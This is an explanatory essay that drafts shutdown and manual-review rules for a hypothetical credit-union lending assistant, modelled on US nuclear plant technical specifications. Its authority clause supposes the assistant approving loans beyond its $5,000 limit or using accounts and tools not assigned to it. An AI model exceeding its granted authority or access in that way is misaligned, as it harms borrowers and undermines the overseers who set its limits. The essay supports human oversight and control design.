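Raising the trigger's threshold would reduce officials' work but would add missed cases. It would be better for each alarm to start an automatic lesser measure and a second test, so that officials have to consider a shutdown only if the system fails both tests. If the tests make unrelated mistakes, officials would see about 13 cases a year, roughly nine of them real. They should see a case without waiting for the second test if the lesser measure isn't working or the possible harm is very large.

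## Rewriting a four-item list so that it can be applied

The illustrative four-item list requires a halt after a regulator's order, documented harm, an unauthorised decision, or behaviour that cannot be explained. Published advice can be just as vague. The *AI Incident Response Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use AI, lists "clearly discriminatory decisions at scale" among its reasons to shut down immediately, but gives no number for "scale". Its checklist for putting a system back into service is better because it requires a tested fix and sign-off from the business owner.

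Nuclear engineers have a format that would improve such lists, and it works for something as ordinary as a lending assistant.

### The form of a nuclear operating limit

*§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, governs the documents that set a US nuclear plant's shutdown conditions. It has two main levels of limit. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, such as the maximum pressure in its cooling system, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission. If the plant falls below a "limiting condition for operation", a minimum standard for equipment or performance, the operator must either shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that the specifications permit.

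The numbers come from the plant's safety analysis. In an NRC training example, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the limit is also 1,325.

Each entry gives a condition, an action and a time. One entry in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse plants concerns core reactivity, a measure of how readily the fuel sustains a chain reaction. The measured value must stay within 1% (in the unit Δk/k) of the value that engineers predicted. If it does not, the operator has these duties:

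| Condition | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A. Measured reactivity is outside the limit | Re-evaluate the core design and safety analysis, determine that the core is acceptable for continued operation, and set appropriate operating restrictions | 7 days |
| B. The operator has not completed those actions in time | Put the reactor in hot standby, which stops the chain reaction | 6 hours |

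*Core Reactivity*, which gives the McGuire plant's reasons for the limit, explains that a gap may mean the assumptions or models used to design the core are inaccurate. The limit can therefore apply when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The operator has a week to show that the core is acceptable despite the gap, but does not have to explain the gap completely.

Another entry is stricter when the cause is unknown. The NRC allows up to ten gallons a minute of coolant leakage from identified sources, but only one from unidentified sources.

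### A policy for a lending assistant

Suppose a US credit union uses an AI assistant that decides about 400 loan applications a week. It can approve or refuse loans of up to $5,000, passes larger applications to a loan officer, and writes the letters to applicants. The following policy is an illustration, not a recommended law. Its numbers are invented, and a real lender would have to work out its own from its records.

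> **Definitions.** "Halt" means the assistant makes no decisions and sends no letters, and loan officers handle every application. "Manual checks" means the assistant keeps working, but a loan officer must open each file and confirm the decision before it takes effect. An "error" is a decision that breaks the credit union's written lending rules, given the facts in the file. A duty loan officer must be available whenever the assistant is running.

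Manual checks are a less drastic measure than shutdown. At ten minutes a file, 80 files a day would take about 13 hours, so the credit union needs two officers who can drop other work. The words "given the facts in the file" mean that a refusal is not an error if the applicant forgot to mention a second job.

> **1. Orders.** The general counsel must halt the assistant if a public authority sends the credit union a written order that cites a legal power and that the credit union can obey only by halting the assistant. The halt must happen by the deadline in the order or, if the order has none, within four hours of its arrival. The assistant stays off until the authority withdraws the order or a court suspends it. If an authority asks for a halt in any other way, the general counsel must reply in writing within two working days.

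The general counsel decides because the question is a legal one. A telephone call cannot trigger this clause. Once the halt begins, an appeal alone cannot end it. "Can obey only by halting" covers an order that requires a shutdown without mentioning one, like the order that took Fable 5 offline. It does not cover an order to stop lending in one state if the credit union can block applicants there. Four hours gives loan officers time to take over open applications. The duty to reply makes it harder for staff to ignore an informal warning.

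> **2. Harm.** A loan officer must review every complaint within two working days, and 50 randomly chosen decisions every week. For each error, the officer must correct the decision and record what the error cost the applicant, and an engineer must search the log for similar errors by the end of the next working day. The chief risk officer must halt the assistant within four hours if the records for any 30 days contain ten errors with the same cause, or total costs to applicants of more than $10,000. The assistant stays off until an engineer has removed the causes and the assistant has decided the affected applications correctly in a test.

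The weekly sample is necessary because people who are wrongly refused a loan often don't know it. If an error affects one decision in 20, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one example. The officer's record settles what "documented" means.

If ten errors share one cause, more will probably follow soon. Ten unrelated errors in 30 days would be about 0.6% of decisions, which might be a lower error rate than the loan officers'. The clause counts only harm to applicants because the board can decide how many bad loans the credit union can afford. The test uses the affected applications because the assistant is known to get them wrong.

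> **3. Authority.** The assistant may lend a borrower at most $5,000 in any 30 days, including fees added to the loan. If the loan ledger shows that the assistant has approved more, the duty loan officer must begin manual checks within one hour. The chief risk officer must halt the assistant within four hours if the total is above $10,000, or if access records show that it has used an account or tool the credit union did not assign to it. Normal operation resumes when an engineer has fixed the cause and the assistant has handled 1,000 test applications near the limit without exceeding it.

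The phrase "in any 30 days" applies the limit to the borrower's total. The ledger is the evidence because it records what the assistant approved, whatever the assistant reports. Even a $1 excess requires manual checks because it means that the ordinary software that should enforce the limit has failed, and the next breach could be much larger. The duty officer makes the first decision because the chief risk officer may be asleep. If the assistant passes all 1,000 tests, and the tests resemble real applications near the limit, the credit union can be about 95% confident that the assistant would exceed the limit in fewer than 0.3% of such cases.

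> **4. Unexpected results.** Before each quarter, the risk team must file a formula that forecasts the approval rate from applicants' incomes, debts and credit records. If Monday's report shows that the previous week's rate differed from the forecast by more than eight percentage points, the duty loan officer must begin manual checks that day. By 5 p.m. on Thursday, either an engineer must identify a cause and show that changing it brings the rate back to the forecast, or two loan officers must recheck 100 of that week's decisions and find no more than two errors. If neither happens, the chief risk officer must halt the assistant by 9 p.m. that day. Normal operation resumes when staff have met either condition.

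This clause is the closest to the core reactivity entry. It replaces "cannot be explained" with a gap between a measurement and a prediction. Eight points is wide enough to avoid most chance alarms. If the true approval rate were 60%, chance alone would trigger a five-point limit about twice a year and an eight-point limit about once in 20 years.

The recheck gives staff an alternative when the cause lies outside the assistant. If a factory closes and 70 laid-off workers apply for loans, an engineer may find nothing to fix, but the loan officers can still confirm that the decisions were right. The risk team must file the formula in advance so that nobody can adjust the forecast to fit the result. Similarly, the NRC lets operators adjust predicted reactivity to match measurements only during roughly the first 60 days of full-power operation after refuelling.

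> **5. Other dangers.** The chief risk officer may halt the assistant for up to 72 hours if it does something that no other clause covers and the officer records evidence that this is likely to cost an applicant more than $1,000 or expose private data before staff can correct it. The board's risk committee may extend the halt once, by up to 14 days, while it writes a specific clause. The assistant restarts when the halt expires, unless the new clause requires it to stay off.

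"May" leaves room for judgement because nobody can set a good threshold for an unforeseen danger. The time limit makes a mistaken halt tolerable. The committee has to write a specific clause so that the same problem does not come up under clause 5 every month.

> **6. Using the clauses together.**
> - Staff must take the action a clause requires even if no other clause applies.
> - If several clauses apply, staff must take the strictest action by the earliest deadline. The assistant returns to normal operation only when staff have met the conditions of every clause that applied.
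> - Deadlines run from when the evidence enters the credit union's records, even if nobody has read it.
> - If the facts are still uncertain at a deadline, staff must act as if the condition for a halt or manual checks were met.
> - If the person named in a clause does not answer within 15 minutes, the next person on a written duty list decides.
> - If the ledger or the decision log stops recording, the duty loan officer must halt the assistant within one hour and keep it off until recording resumes.
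> - After 20 days of manual checks in any 90-day period, the chief risk officer must halt the assistant until the board's risk committee approves a restart.

### What changes when clauses combine

The word "or" in the original list means that one item is enough for a halt. The list doesn't cover restarting, which usually requires that none of the items still applies. If a regulator orders a halt and an engineer then finds a fault, the system should stay off until the regulator withdraws the order and someone fixes the fault. The NRC devotes a chapter, with worked examples, to the connectors "AND" and "OR".

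When two clauses conflict, clause 6 makes the stricter one prevail. Suppose a payroll company changes its file format on a Friday and the assistant starts reading some salaries as zero. By the afternoon an engineer has found 12 wrongful refusals, so clause 2 requires a halt within four hours. The approval rate may also fall far enough for clause 4 to apply on Monday, but that clause would let the assistant keep running under manual checks until Thursday. Without clause 6, a manager would probably choose clause 4.

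Nuclear plants cannot always follow the strictest entry, because one failed support system could put many others in breach. If a system is in breach solely because its support system has failed, the operator generally follows only the entry for the support system. The operator must also check whether the plant has lost a safety function, and take further action if it has. A credit union with five clauses can do without this exception.

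The NRC tracks the deadline for each condition separately, and warns that an operator could keep a plant running indefinitely by alternating between conditions without ever meeting the limit. Plants must therefore cap the total time. The lending assistant could loop similarly if it missed its forecast every few weeks and passed a recheck each time, so clause 6 limits the days of manual checks.

At nuclear plants, the deadline normally runs from when a senior licensed operator on shift determines that the plant does not meet a limit. This is reasonable because such an operator is always in charge of the control room. Under the same rule, a manager at a credit union could delay the deadline by leaving an alert unopened, so the credit union's deadline runs from the time of the record.

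Facts are often still uncertain at a deadline. A loan officer might have two days to review a complaint and still be waiting for the applicant's payslip on the second evening. Under clause 6, the complaint counts as an error until the payslip arrives. The NRC is slightly more forgiving when staff discover that they have missed a scheduled test. It gives them 24 hours or the test's normal interval, whichever is longer, to complete the test, but only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. If they still have not done the test by then, they must treat the limit as breached.

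Shutting the system down while the facts are uncertain suits a lender, since a needless halt mostly leads to overtime and slower decisions. An ambulance service, where a needless halt can lead to deaths, might choose to keep the system running by default.

The duty list also comes from nuclear practice. A plant manager must name in writing who takes over in the manager's absence. When the shift supervisor leaves the control room of a running reactor, someone with an active senior operator's licence must take command.

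The general clause needs the most care, because a vague clause at the end of a list can make the precise ones pointless. Clause 4 sets a limit of eight points between the approval rate and the forecast. Suppose the gap is seven points and the chief risk officer feels uneasy. If clause 5 applied to anything worrying, the officer could halt the assistant anyway, and the limit would have no effect. The words "that no other clause covers" prevent this, because clause 4 already covers approval rates, including those within the limit.

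Nuclear specifications use similar wording. One plant's *Limiting Conditions for Operation* reserves its general shutdown clause for circumstances "in excess of those addressed in the specification". In the Westinghouse specifications, the general clause applies when operators have not completed the required actions or when no entry provides an action. They must then begin to act within an hour and reach hot standby within seven hours. Some entries also refer operators to this clause, for example when every required leak detector has failed. The lending policy's rule about a broken log has the same basis, because the other clauses cannot be applied without evidence.

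The nuclear clause requires a shutdown, while clause 5 only permits one. A reactor has a known set of equipment, so a failure that matches no entry is probably serious. A language model does something slightly new every day, so a mandatory clause would halt the assistant too often.

### Five cases under both versions

The old list leaves so much open that a cautious reader and a relaxed reader could disagree about all five of these cases.

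| Case | Old list, cautious reader | Old list, relaxed reader | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank examiner telephones to suggest a pause | Halt: a regulator has asked | No halt: a suggestion is not an order | No halt. The general counsel replies in writing within two working days |
| The assistant reads a nurse's monthly pay as annual pay and refuses a $3,000 loan | Halt: the complaint documents harm | No halt: nobody has verified the harm | No halt. A loan officer corrects the decision, and an engineer looks for similar errors |
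| The assistant approves a $5,000 loan and adds a $50 fee | Halt: $5,050 is over the limit | No halt: the loan itself is within the limit | Manual checks within an hour |
| The approval rate is 49% when the forecast was 60% | Halt: nobody can explain the change | No halt: weaker applicants must have applied | Manual checks on Monday, and a halt on Thursday unless staff find the cause or the decisions pass a recheck |
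| Approval letters start with "Great news!" instead of "We are pleased to tell you" | Halt: nobody can say why | No halt: the model varies its wording | No action |

The cautious reader halts the assistant in five cases, while the relaxed reader never halts it. The new policy doesn't require an immediate halt in any of the five, but two lead to manual checks.

Some of these answers could change as staff learn more. If the engineer looking into the nurse's case finds nine more applicants with the same problem, clause 2 requires a halt. If a misread payslip format explains the fall in approvals, the assistant may have wrongly refused about 44 people in a week, far more than ten, so finding the cause would bring the halt forward. An engineer might be tempted to stop looking, but that would almost certainly only delay the halt until Thursday. An unexplained fall requires a halt then unless the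 decisions pass a recheck, which they almost certainly would not.

Five cases invented by the drafter are a weak test of the policy. The credit union could ask ten employees who did not help write the policy to apply it to 20 real complaints, then rewrite any clause they disagree on. It should also check the answers they agree on, because all ten could apply a badly chosen threshold in the same way.

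### Ambiguities worth leaving

The definition of "error" depends on lending rules that take judgement to apply. If the rules require a "stable income", two officers may disagree about whether a freelance musician has one. The credit union could define stability in months, but it would need separate definitions for seasonal workers, new graduates and people returning from parental leave. A disputed file changes the count by only one, so the extra definitions would matter only when the count was near ten.

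"The same cause" is also open to argument. One engineer might treat every misread payslip as a single fault, while another might count each payslip format separately. A complete catalogue of causes would need revision after every software update. The $10,000 limit achieves much of what a catalogue would with less effort, because it applies however the engineer groups the errors. Nobody could calculate a percentage to replace "likely" in clause 5, because the danger would have only just appeared.

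Precise rules also take more work to read. TSTF's *Writer's Guide for Plant-Specific Improved Technical Specifications* (2010), from an industry task force, has more than 60 pages on the format, style and content of nuclear specifications. That effort makes sense for trained operators at dozens of plants, but a duty loan officer with an hour to act needs a policy of two or three pages.

Deleting a word sometimes makes a clause clearer. The core reactivity limit for the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse reactor, referred to "normalized" predicted values, meaning predictions that engineers had adjusted to match measurements. This adjustment is optional early in a fuel cycle, so an operator might have thought the limit did not apply until someone had made the adjustment. The NRC accepted the deletion of "normalized" so that operators would not misapply the limit.

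Two gaps in the lending policy are more serious than its vague wording. If the approval rate drifted by three points a quarter and the risk team updated its formula each time to match, clause 4 would never apply, even though the rate could fall from 60% to 48% in a year. The committee could prevent this by comparing each new formula with the original.

The other gap is discrimination. The overall approval rate could stay at exactly 60% while approvals fell for older applicants and rose for younger ones. A real lender would need a separate clause comparing approval rates between groups, and legal advice on how to write it. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for personal loans about their race, so the credit union would have to estimate some of the figures that clause depends on.
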